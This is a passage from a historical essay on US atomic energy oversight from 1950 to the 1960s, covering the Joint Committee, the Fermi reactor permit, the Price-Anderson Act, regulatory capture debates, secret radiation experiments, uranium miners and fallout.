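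In the same letter McMahon urged Truman to take the question to the American people and the United Nations. In January 1950, however, he handled it in closed meetings. On January 9 he read the scientists' report aloud to the Joint Committee. On January 20 General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented the Chiefs' rebuttal. McMahon told reporters only that the members had discussed national defense. Truman treated the Chiefs' paper as confidential advice, so Lilienthal could not send it to the General Advisory Committee, and the scientists could not reply to a rebuttal the legislators had already heard.

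The commissioners testified on January 27. Charles Elston, the Republican who had attacked the sharing of industrial secrets in 1946, pressed them to say where they stood. Commissioner Sumner Pike eventually disclosed that in November three of the five had opposed an all-out effort. Neither he nor his colleague Henry Smyth would say whether he still opposed it.

Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, the three officials Truman had asked for a recommendation, met on the morning of January 31. Lilienthal asked for a review of the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction before any decision on the hydrogen bomb. Acheson answered that pressure from Congress made delay impossible. They reached Truman's office at about 12:35 and left with his approval within ten minutes. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that the Commission would continue work on all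 atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or super bomb".

### How much did the committee change?

The Joint Committee deserves less credit for the decision than one observer, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, gives it. The Joint Chiefs wanted to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and Acheson's staff had reached the same position. Truman told Lilienthal that Soviet behavior left him no choice, and he announced his decision before the committee had finished writing its recommendation.

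McMahon and Borden did make delay politically difficult. Lilienthal needed time for his policy review, and by January he could not get it. But McMahon and Borden did not get everything they wanted. Truman told the Commission to establish whether the weapon was feasible, at a pace to be agreed with the Defense Department, and Smyth persuaded the committee to soften its demands for a crash program.

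The committee's right to information also unexpectedly gave officials who wanted to keep a discussion private a reason to exclude the Commission, the civilian agency that Congress watched most closely. On January 31 Acheson proposed a wider study of national strategy that left out the Commission's chairman, Lilienthal. According to the Department of Energy, one of Acheson's reasons was that the Commission would have to tell the Joint Committee about the study, which Lilienthal did not dispute.

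The committee's staff kept pressing the Commission over the hydrogen bomb even after the United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952. Hewlett and Holl write in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that Carl Durham, the committee's acting chairman, went to Eisenhower the day after his inauguration and told him about a massive chronology in which the staff argued that the Commission had lacked enthusiasm for the weapon. Dean, the Commission's chairman at the time, had supported the hydrogen bomb and had once been McMahon's law partner.

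### Strauss against Anderson

Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the Commission in the summer of 1953. The choice should have pleased the Joint Committee, since one of its senior Republicans, Bourke Hickenlooper, had suggested him, according to Power Magazine. The Senate confirmed Strauss in three days.

But Strauss also served as Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy. As the Commission's chairman he had to keep the Joint Committee informed, yet he withheld some information because he believed that as an adviser he owed the President confidential counsel.

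Strauss's main opponent was Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat who became the committee's chairman in 1955. The Senate's historian, Richard Baker, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, traces their feud partly to Strauss's opposition in 1953 to plans for the Tennessee Valley Authority to sell power to the Commission's plants, and to his refusal to support Oppenheimer against charges of disloyalty. But Baker thinks the main cause was Anderson's conviction that Congress must take part in the work of executive agencies. On that view, Strauss's secrecy kept Anderson from doing his job.

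Strauss also resisted other committees. In December 1955 a Senate antitrust subcommittee held a hearing on the Commission's contract with a private power company, and two days later he wrote to the Attorney General about it. The Justice Department (1956) concluded that officers of a commission like this one could invoke executive privilege, the President's claim to keep some information from Congress, when doing executive work. They had to invoke it if the President told them to.

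The Joint Committee had a better claim to information than the antitrust subcommittee, because the Atomic Energy Act required the Commission to keep it informed. Smyth agreed in January 1950 that this duty might make it difficult to claim privilege. Strauss, as the Commission's chairman, nevertheless resisted for several years with the support of a friendly President.

The committee did better after Strauss declined reappointment in 1958 and Eisenhower chose John McCone to succeed him. The committee's senators agreed to confirm McCone only after he assured them, in public and closed hearings, that he shared their view of how the Commission should work. McCone later sided with the committee on Commission programs, even against the President's budget policy. In 1959 Anderson led the successful Senate fight against confirming Strauss as Secretary of Commerce.

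After this victory, it became harder to distinguish the Joint Committee's role from that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which it oversaw. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 of "a shadowy and blurred understanding" about which decisions belonged to each body, and he wanted a law to settle it. Members who had helped choose a project in private would later have to judge publicly whether it had been a good idea.

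### What the rest of Congress saw

When a united Joint Committee brought a bill to the floor, Congress almost always passed it, even if the administration strongly objected. Other members seldom had an alternative to consider. Separate House and Senate committees might have produced rival bills, but the Joint Committee sent both chambers the same one. Hosmer said that the committee made every effort to write reports all its members could accept, and published separate views only when they disagreed on something fundamental. By the time a bill reached the floor, the committee and the executive had already done much of their bargaining in private.

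Some of this deference was voluntary. Green and Rosenthal found that few members of Congress knew much about atomic energy or took a strong interest in it. But a member who did take an interest could do little, because the committee held information that no other committee could obtain.

Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, had a better chance than most members of Congress of learning about the country's atomic weapons. He had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, and chaired a subcommittee on foreign relations. Yet the military refused to tell that subcommittee where it kept atomic weapons overseas. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Symington learned how many weapons the military had, where they were, and how the Pentagon bought them only after he obtained a seat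 on the Joint Committee in 1971.

His experience shows how badly the committee's sole jurisdiction suited the stockpile of the 1960s. The military held almost all of it, and part of it was in allied countries. The committees responsible for the armed forces and foreign policy needed to know about those weapons to do their work, and the military could turn them away.

Symington was also shocked by how close the Joint Committee was to the people it supervised. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and wanted billions of dollars' worth of ships and submarines. To Symington, the committee's staff seemed allied with Rickover's supporters in the Navy.

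### Expertise and a shared mission

The committee's defenders could point out that its members stayed long enough to learn a difficult subject, had staff to help them, and heard about decisions in time to change them. They could also stand up to the military. One admirer credits them with saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, from hostile admirals. Few committees have had as much leverage over an executive agency, and Green and Rosenthal thought that ordinary committees would almost certainly have produced a smaller atomic program with less advanced technology.

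Secrecy was another reason for a small committee. As Vandenberg had expected in 1945, officials trusted it with information they denied to others. But Edwin Johnson, by then a member, mentioned the Super on a New York television program on November 1, 1949, while criticizing scientists for leaking secrets. Truman later told Lilienthal that he could have had the question of the Super examined quietly if Johnson had not spoken.

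The case against the committee begins with the same record of results. Green and Rosenthal saw its "positive sense of mission" as its essential quality. Its members wanted the country to use more nuclear technology, first in weapons and later also in power stations. They could be very hard on an official who moved too slowly, but they were much less likely to ask whether a program should exist or whether the country already had enough bombs. When Lilienthal resigned, Truman said he wanted a successor who would not let the Joint Committee or the military run away with the program. He evidently saw the committee, like the military, as an advocate he had to resist.

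Its members also had local reasons for enthusiasm. Anderson's state had Los Alamos, and Henry Jackson, another long-serving member, came from Washington, where Hanford was located. Green and Rosenthal found that regional interests rarely divided the committee, partly because its members came from all over the country. This geographic spread prevented fights over contracts but did not bring in skeptics.

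Other legislators might have supplied the missing skepticism about an ordinary committee's work, but they lacked the facts to judge whether this committee's eighteen members were doing their work well. Green and Rosenthal therefore concluded that the committee was largely free of direct accountability to Congress. The 1946 Act required members to report to their own chambers "from time to time" and let them decide when. In 1974 Symington sponsored a bill to make them report every year. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) shows that by December the bill had passed both chambers and was waiting for President Gerald Ford's signature. Congress abolished the committee less than three years later.

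## How did the Commission come to promote the industry it regulated?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it practically illegal for a private company to own a nuclear power station. In 1954 Congress changed the law so that companies could build reactors, and gave the Atomic Energy Commission a dual mandate, the legal duty both to promote the new industry and to regulate its safety. Almost no industry existed yet, so the Commission had to help create one and then judge whether its reactors were safe.

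### Why Congress let companies in

Lilienthal began the public campaign against the law he had administered. In June 1950, four months after leaving the Commission, he wrote in the magazine *Collier's* that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state" than the American atomic industry.

The same summer, Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company offered to have his company pay for reactors that produced both electricity and plutonium (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). The government would buy the plutonium for bombs, and this income would subsidize electricity that was too expensive to compete with other sources. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical made a similar offer in the fall. In January 1951 the Commission agreed to let companies' engineers study its secret reactor data.

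The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity. A presidential commission warned in 1952 that fossil fuels might run short as early as 1975, which left more than twenty years to prepare. Foreign competition made politicians more impatient. Britain was making progress on nuclear power, and many officials feared that the Soviet Union would be the first to offer nuclear power stations to countries that lacked fuel. Thomas Murray, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in October 1953 that "power hungry countries will gravitate toward the USSR" if it won the nuclear power race.

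That December, President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August, and he wanted to warn people about nuclear war while offering some hope. He proposed an international agency that would collect fissionable material from the nuclear powers and supply it for peaceful uses. He admitted privately that the plan would favor the United States, which had the larger stockpile. Mazuzan and Walker call the speech partly propaganda but think he sincerely wanted to put the technology to better use. In February 1954 he asked Congress to let private companies develop nuclear power at home.

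The companies were interested but would not pay the whole cost, so the Commission had to fund the first large power station itself, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1953. The Commission owned the reactor, which Westinghouse based on its work for Rickover's submarine program, and sold the steam to a local utility that owned the turbines. Most witnesses at the Joint Committee's hearings that summer said private nuclear power would need government help.

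### What the 1954 Act said

The Commission drafted two bills, but Sterling Cole, the New York Republican who chaired the Joint Committee, refused to introduce them because he thought they gave the President too much power. The committee wrote its own, and its lawyer, George Norris Jr., took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which covered an industry whose failures rarely endangered people nearby.

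The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on August 30, let companies own and operate reactors under licenses from the Commission. The government kept ownership of the fuel because the Joint Committee doubted that Congress would let private companies own enough of it to make a weapon. The Act also introduced compulsory patent licensing for five years, to stop a few firms with government contracts from using their head start to dominate the industry.

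The promotional half of the dual mandate is still in the U.S. Code (2023), which calls for a program "to encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" as far as is consistent with national defense and public health and safety. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954) also states in its opening findings that private use of the government's property in this field "must be regulated in the national interest".

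Read literally, the Act put safety ahead of promotion, but it did not define an acceptable risk and left that decision to the agency that was supposed to get reactors built. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of the dangers in the Act's legislative history. The House and Senate reports said it had become "evident" that wider participation need not endanger the public, although nobody had yet run a large commercial reactor. Francis McCune, who managed General Electric's atomic business, expected his industry to become one of the most heavily regulated in the country and mainly wanted clear rules.

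In 1956 the Commission's officials defended its dual role of promoting and regulating the industry. Most American reactor experts worked for the Commission or its contractors, and the officials argued that a separate safety agency would struggle to recruit good people and would lose daily contact with the laboratories. Strauss told Anderson that sound regulation helped the industry grow. These were reasonable arguments for a new technology, but combining the duties also meant that the people checking a reactor would depend on colleagues and companies that wanted it to succeed.

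### A breeder reactor near Detroit

Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, wanted to build one of the most advanced reactors yet proposed. He organized the Power Reactor Development Company to own it, and a larger group of utilities and manufacturers to design it. In August 1955 the Commission accepted the project into its Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which offered government assistance to companies that built reactors. The plant, which Cisler named after Enrico Fermi, would produce 100 megawatts of electricity. Its site on Lake Erie was about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 miles from Toledo, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961).

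The Fermi reactor was a fast breeder. Most power reactors use water or another material to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder leaves them fast and uses the spare neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, so it can produce at least as much fuel as it consumes. Its coolant, liquid sodium, carries heat away very well but can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

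A small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho partly melted on November 29, 1955, after researchers drastically reduced its cooling on purpose to study its behavior. When the chief scientist wanted to stop the chain reaction, the operator misunderstood him and used a slow motor to lower the control rods. The scientist hit a faster control, but part of the core had already melted. The whole incident took only two seconds. The chain reaction in a well-designed reactor weakens as the core heats up. In the Idaho reactor it had strengthened under some conditions, and the Fermi reactor would be far larger.

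The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed Cisler's plans and wrote to the Commission's general manager on June 6, 1956, that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The panel worried that melted fuel might collect and start another chain reaction, releasing enough energy to break open the containment building. It asked for more experiments and a bigger test breeder, but doubted that the results would arrive before the company wanted to start operating.

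Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the panel's work on the reactor, explained the letter to the Commission's staff. Everyone on the panel had agreed to it, but members differed about whether research would provide the missing assurance. Brooks put his confidence at about 95 percent, while some colleagues put theirs as low as 50. He warned that new technologies always produced surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that engineers could best find them by running a prototype first. He didn't tell the Commission to refuse the permit. He thought the panel should judge the danger cautiously and let the commissioners decide how much risk to accept, given the program's national importance.

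### The permit

The commissioners were under pressure to move faster. Clarence Cannon, the Missouri Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, wanted the government to build reactors itself. On June 28 he attacked Strauss for relying on companies that were making little progress. Strauss replied that the Detroit group would break ground on August 8 and that he had accepted an invitation to attend. The Commission had not yet decided whether to give the group a permit.

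The next day Murray read the safety panel's conclusions aloud to Cannon's subcommittee, arguing that they showed a need for more research money. He also told Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, about them. The Commission sent the Joint Committee the panel's letter but asked it to keep the contents confidential, and the committee sent the letter back. The Commission also refused to give a copy to the governor of Michigan. Officials argued that advisers would stop being frank if their advice became public. The Commission released the letter in October, two months after granting the permit.

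The Commission's licensing staff had no research laboratory and got most of their information from the company, the safety panel and the Commission's reactor developers. They agreed with the panel about the unsolved problems but were more optimistic about solving them. They recommended a conditional permit, which would let the company build the reactor but not run it until the Commission was satisfied that it was safe.

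The commissioners voted on August 1. Harold Vance, a former car company executive, acknowledged that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety. But he thought the chances of solving the problems were good, and that waiting "might delay a very important program". Strauss and Willard Libby, a chemist, agreed with him. Murray voted against the permit, and the fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, was seriously ill. Murray asked his colleagues to mention in the press release that the vote had not been unanimous, but they refused.

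### The unions go to court

On August 31 three labor unions asked the Commission to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. The largest, Walter Reuther's United Automobile Workers, had many members around Detroit. The unions had political motives as well as safety concerns. Organized labor favored publicly owned power, 1956 was an election year, and Anderson had urged Reuther to intervene. A union official wrote to Reuther that the case would show Strauss was willing to relax safety rules to prove that private enterprise could build reactors. But the panel's letter also gave the unions a serious argument, which they could not have made if Murray had kept quiet.

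The Commission held hearings while construction went on. *Atomic Energy Law*, a law review article, records that the Commission confirmed the permit in 1959 and that a federal appeals court then set it aside. The judges thought the Commission had to settle the safety question before construction began. They also wanted "compelling reasons" for putting a reactor so close to a large city.

The Supreme Court reversed this ruling seven to two on June 12, 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the 1954 Act allowed the Commission to proceed in two steps, making a full safety finding only before a reactor began operating. He reasoned that reactors were changing quickly and that engineers might solve problems during construction. He also took Congress's failure to change the procedure as a sign that it approved.

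Anderson had objected to that last argument when the government used it. He told the government's lawyer, Archibald Cox, that the Joint Committee had muted its criticism only because the case was in court. Cox thought the real question of safety would come up later, when the company applied to run the plant. But he also believed the courts had no power to second-guess the Commission on safety, so it could make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

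Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that once "millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant" and not the public. His argument was even stronger in this case because the Commission had chosen the project for its own demonstration program. If it had refused to let the finished reactor run, it would have been admitting its own mistake as well as the company's.

The Commission allowed the reactor to start in 1963. On October 5, 1966, a zirconium plate came loose inside it and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, melting some of the fuel. Engineers had added the plate at the bottom of the vessel as a safety measure, in case melted fuel fell there. Operators shut the reactor down, and nobody was injured. The company repaired the reactor and restarted it in 1970, but it closed for good in 1972.

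Both sides could cite the accident as evidence. The containment building stayed intact and the people of Detroit were unharmed, as the Commission's staff had predicted. But the accident came from a small detail that nobody had thought dangerous, exactly the kind of surprise Brooks had expected. A prototype in a remote place might have revealed it at much less risk.

### How bad could an accident be?

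In July 1956 Anderson asked the Commission for a thorough study of what a reactor accident could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York carried it out, and the Commission sent their report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, to the Joint Committee in March 1957. Most people called it by its document number, WASH-740.

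Kenneth Downes and his team at Brookhaven imagined a reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, close to a large body of water and about 30 miles from a major city. They assumed it had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, the radioactive fragments left when atoms split. They calculated the effects of three accidents under different weather conditions and with radioactive particles of different sizes.

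| Accident in WASH-740 | What escapes from the containment building | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained release | Nothing | None likely | None likely |
| Partial release | The gases and iodine, and 1 percent of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Worst case | Half of all fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

Property damage in the worst case ranged from $500,000 to about $7 billion. The ranges were wide largely because of the weather, since the same release could blow away harmlessly or settle on a town. The team generally chose pessimistic values when it was uncertain, but it warned that an extreme combination of conditions could cause more damage than its worst case, and it refused to set an upper limit.

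The team had much more trouble estimating how likely such accidents were. Reactors had not been running long enough to provide useful statistics, and nobody could assign reliable probabilities to all the failures that might lead to a disaster, so the team relied on expert opinion. Some specialists refused to give numbers, but others put the chance of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. The study said these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

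Downes and his colleagues nevertheless used the most pessimistic figure to estimate the danger to an ordinary American. If each of 100 reactors had a one in 100,000 chance of a major accident each year, there would be an average of one such accident every thousand years. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year. In a country of about 170 million people, each person's chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year would be roughly one in 50 million, compared with about one in 5,000 for car accidents.

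The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is misleading. Car deaths happen every day across the country, so their average helps predict next year's total. Reactors would cause no deaths in nearly every year and then might cause thousands in one place, so an average of three a year would not describe any actual year. The reactor average also depends on a probability that the team had just said it could not support. Strauss told the Joint Committee that experts thought a major accident extremely unlikely, while opponents of his policy quoted the deaths and the $7 billion.

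### Who would pay?

The possibility of such an accident worried companies as well as the public. Insurers formed pools and offered about $60 million of liability coverage for each reactor, four times the most they had ever provided to any other American industry. Manufacturers and utilities said this was not enough. In March 1957 McCune told the Joint Committee that General Electric would stop work on a large power station at Dresden, Illinois, unless Congress protected it from further claims.

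The Commission had proposed in 1956 that the government cover all damages above the private insurance. Its staff argued that any fixed limit would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. Anderson wanted a limit because he doubted that Congress would approve an open-ended commitment. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars.

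In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price of Illinois. After an accident, private insurers would pay first, and the government would add up to $500 million. The companies would owe nothing beyond the combined total of about $560 million, although Congress could vote more money later. The cap was about 8 percent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case, before any payments for deaths or injuries. The act also added a finding, now in *42 USC 2012*, that described its purpose in terms close to the dual mandate: "to protect the public and to encourage the development" of the industry.

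Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the Joint Committee, strongly supported nuclear power but opposed the bill. He argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the whole risk, the government should build reactors at isolated sites instead of helping companies put them near cities. Supporters could answer that without the law, victims might have had to sue a bankrupt utility. Both arguments were sound, because the law made compensation more certain but removed a reason for companies to be careful. Few other members took an interest, and the House struggled to keep enough members present for the debate before passing the bill by voice vote.

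Anderson used the bill to change how the Commission licensed reactors. After the Fermi dispute, he added clauses that made the safety panel permanent by law, required it to publish its reports, and required a public hearing on each reactor. The Commission disliked them but accepted them to get the liability protection. McCune and the insurers had supported Anderson's clauses, so in this case the industry was more willing than its regulator to make licensing more open.

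In 1964, with the Price-Anderson Act due to expire in 1967, the Commission asked Brookhaven to update WASH-740. Companies were planning much larger reactors, which would contain more fission products, and the draft results were much worse. One estimate put deaths as high as 45,000. The researchers still had no reliable way to show how unlikely such an accident was, and officials feared the public's reaction. The Commission told the Joint Committee in 1965 that the damage could be greater than the 1957 study had suggested, but it did not publish the new work. Congress extended the act that year. The public saw the papers only in 1973, after critics of nuclear power threatened to sue for them.

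### Was it capture?

When a regulator behaves like this, critics often say the industry has captured it, meaning that it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. In an early account of the problem, *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that agencies go through a life cycle. A public campaign creates an energetic regulator, the public loses interest, and the regulator gradually starts protecting the companies it deals with every day. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit from the start. A few companies can gain a lot from a favorable rule, while each citizen loses too little to organize against it.

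Bernstein's account fits the Commission badly, because the Commission did not start out as a tough regulator of private companies. Congress told it to promote and regulate the industry in the same law. Stigler's account is closer, since companies had lobbied for the 1954 Act and threatened to stop work without the liability law. But a law that helps an industry can also help the public, so the industry's benefit alone does not prove capture.

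Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture should define the public interest clearly enough for others to dispute the definition, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

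The Fermi permit meets only part of this test. If the public interest required proof of safety before anyone built a large experimental reactor near a city, the permit clearly departed from it, as Vance nearly admitted. Cisler certainly pushed for the permit, and he had chosen the groundbreaking date more than a month before the safety panel met. But the commissioners had their own reasons to approve it. A week before they voted, the House had narrowly defeated a bill that would have ordered the Commission to build reactors itself, and Strauss wanted to prove that private companies could do the job. He might well have voted the same way if Cisler had never called him.

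The industry obviously influenced the Price-Anderson Act, but harm to the public is harder to establish. The ceiling on compensation was bad for potential victims, but Congress set it. The Commission, which the industry had supposedly captured, had asked for unlimited coverage.

The strongest evidence of capture concerns where companies could build reactors. In the late 1940s the Commission's safety advisers calculated the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, as 0.01 times the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed a radius of one mile. Using the Commission's rough ratio of four units of heat to one of electricity, the Fermi plant would have needed a radius of more than six miles, but its site covered only about one and a half square miles. The formula assumed that a reactor had no containment building, so engineers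 had good reason to revise it once they began adding them. But utilities also wanted reactors close to their customers to save on transmission lines. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the industry's insistence played "a vital part" in persuading the Commission to rely on engineering rather than distance in its 1962 site rules. That comes close to meeting the test for capture, although honest confidence in containment buildings may explain some of the change.

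Brian Balogh's *Chain Reaction* (1991) puts more weight on the government's own experts and administrators, who promoted nuclear power before utilities or the public had shown much demand for it. Good evidence supports this view. The Commission paid for Shippingport because no company would, and Strauss wrote in *Reader's Digest* in 1955 that the Creator intended knowledge of the atom to serve mankind. But belief in the technology cannot by itself explain the Fermi vote. Murray, who thought of nuclear power as a divine gift, was the only commissioner to vote against the permit. He trusted the government to develop nuclear power, while Strauss trusted private companies.

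Mazuzan and Walker offer a third account, in which the Commission took safety seriously but had conflicting duties. A new reactor was visible proof of success, while good regulation had no visible result. In late 1960 the commissioners estimated that they spent between a sixth and a third of their time on regulation. Mazuzan and Walker consider the safety record of nuclear facilities up to 1962 excellent, except for the failure to protect uranium miners, and note that the Commission never promised that accidents were impossible. The public gave the Commission little reason to be stricter. In a February 1956 poll, 69 percent of people said they would have no fear of a nuclear plant in their community.

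Mazuzan and Walker worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the old Commission's safety duties. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024), the agency's official history, still takes its first chapter from their book. Mazuzan and Walker say that the agency put no restrictions on them, and their criticism of the Fermi case supports this. They describe the old Commission as "overzealous" in promoting nuclear power. A more serious limitation is that their book ends in 1962, before officials held back the new accident study. That decision is hard to reconcile with putting safety first, though the officials were protecting their own program as much as the industry.

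On this evidence, the Commission's conflicting duties explain its promotion of the industry better than capture by the industry does. Congress had made the companies' success part of the Commission's mission, so they did not have to divert it from that mission to win its support. Industry pressure mattered most when the technical evidence was weak, as it was on how far reactors should be from cities.

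The Joint Committee might have corrected this bias, and in 1956 and 1957 Anderson and Holifield tried. But they wanted more reactors too, and the committee became less tolerant of doubt as the program grew. In April 1963 its members questioned Lilienthal harshly about a lecture in which he had been skeptical of nuclear power. Holifield, who had warned Congress six years earlier about gambling with human lives, told Lilienthal privately that he had "hurt the program, hurt it badly."

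## What did closed oversight miss, and how was it broken up?

The Commission's officials had feared public doubts like Lilienthal's since its first months, and they had hidden or played down evidence that its work was hurting people. Some of that evidence came out only in the 1990s. In January 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed fourteen private citizens to investigate government-funded radiation experiments and ordered federal agencies to open their files to them, including those still secret.

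### Experiments on patients

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, in its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, identified nearly 4,000 experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used radioactive tracers, small amounts of material that let doctors follow a substance through the body, at doses probably similar to those used today. The committee thought most of these tracer studies had done no physical harm. But some researchers gave radioactive iodine to children who could not benefit from it. The committee estimated that the iodine studies exposed about 500 people to more than a minimal risk of thyroid cancer and would cause one or two extra cases among them. In other studies, patients died soon after large doses, and the committee could not tell whether the radiation had hastened their deaths.

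The best-known experiment began under the Army, with doctors injecting plutonium into 18 hospital patients between 1945 and 1947, mainly to learn how the body retains and excretes it. In December 1946 a medical officer of the Manhattan Project recommended releasing a report on two of the patients, because the secrecy rules no longer covered anything in it. Two months later an official at the new Commission objected that the report could lead to "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. The Commission made it secret again at the end of March 1947.

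On April 17, Colonel O. G. Haywood, an officer working for the Commission, turned this reaction into a general instruction. He told staff not to release any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents as secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) printed the wording after Clinton's committee made it public. Congress's definition of Restricted Data did not cover embarrassment. Even so, officials responsible for public relations and insurance were still reviewing medical papers before release in April 1949, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*.

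At the same time, Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, set better rules for future experiments in two letters in 1947, requiring doctors to obtain patients' informed consent and to have some hope that the treatment would help them. But the Commission would declassify older experiments only if they had met the same conditions. None of the seventeen plutonium injections given before his letters had met them, so the better rules became a reason to hide the earlier work. The public could not get the main report on the injections until 1971. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also found little sign that the Commission had told its researchers about Wilson's requirements.

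Outsiders eventually exposed the experiments. In 1986 Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a House subcommittee's report on them, but it attracted little attention. In November 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome told the stories of the plutonium patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*, and Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, opened her department's records. The search also found that the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment for research several hundred times. Congress's auditors had known of thirteen such releases in 1993. Where researchers could reconstruct the doses, they thought direct harm to the public unlikely.

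### The uranium miners

Uranium miners suffered much more physical harm than most of the experimental subjects, though official secrecy explains less of the harm. In 1948 the Commission guaranteed a price for all the uranium ore Americans could mine. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in hundreds of mines on the Colorado Plateau. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that collects underground. Researchers had reported in 1879 that European miners in similar rock were dying of lung cancer, and the first measurements in American mines found even more radon than in the European ones.

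Merril Eisenbud, a health specialist in the Commission's New York office, recommended writing safety requirements into the Commission's contracts with uranium mine operators. The office was already enforcing limits on beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs that had caused at least 27 deaths linked to contractors' plants. Nobody fell ill from beryllium after the limits took effect. Officials in Washington replied that the Atomic Energy Act gave them no authority over the mines, and they took uranium buying away from the New York office. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments could not see why contracts would work for beryllium but not for uranium. The main difference it found was that beryllium made people ill quickly and their cases reached the newspapers, while lung cancer in miners took ten years or more to appear.

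The federal Public Health Service began studying the mines in 1949. Its investigators needed permission to enter private mines, so they promised the owners they would not alarm the miners. In 1951 two scientists showed that the particles radon leaves behind stick to dust and stay in the lungs, which raised the estimated dose 76-fold. The next year Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute planned to tell Colorado doctors about the European deaths. At the request of the Commission's head of biology and medicine, Hueper's director ordered him to cut the passage, and Hueper declined to give the talk. At a closed meeting in January 1956, one of the Commission's doctors said the agency had tentatively decided to "sit tight". Eisenbud answered that if mine owners could not afford ventilation, the Commission should pay more for the ore.

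Congress had at least some warning by 1959, when Duncan Holaday, the engineer who directed the Public Health Service's study, testified that radon levels in early American mines had been considerably higher than those reported in Europe. That year the Commission arranged inspections of the mines it owned and leased out, and radon levels in them fell sharply within ten months, but it left private mines to the states. In 1967 Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, used a 1936 law on government contracts to set the first enforceable federal limit for mines that supplied the government.

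By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in the main study had died of lung cancer, when researchers would normally have expected about 75 deaths. Congress then offered $100,000 to sick miners who could prove enough exposure, but many Navajo families lacked the records to do so.

The government's best defense was that it urgently needed uranium. A federal judge accepted this in 1984 when he ruled that the miners could not sue, although he wrote that their situation "cries for redress". In 1960 a Colorado official reportedly said that a strict limit would stop work at 98 percent of the state's mines. But Clinton's committee found no record of officials citing national security as a reason not to ventilate the mines, and Holaday testified that nobody had told him to hold back on those grounds. Each agency seems to have treated the problem as someone else's job. The Joint Committee could have ended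 the argument by writing a bill giving the Commission the authority it said it lacked.

### Fallout

The Commission found it much harder to control information about fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions, because wind carried the debris to other countries. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout landed on inhabited islands in the Marshalls and on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. The crew had sailed home before anyone could stop them from talking, and news of what had happened spread around the world from Japanese newspapers.

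Scientists then argued in public about how dangerous fallout was to people far from the tests. They knew little about the effects of small doses of radiation, according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the Commission's safety work. The Joint Committee handled fallout better than it had handled the mines, because Holifield held public hearings on it in 1957. Expert bodies lowered their recommended limit for workers to an average of 5 rem (a unit of radiation's biological effect) a year, roughly a third of the old level, and set the limit for large populations at an average of 0.17 rem a year. The Commission put the new limits into effect in January 1961, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

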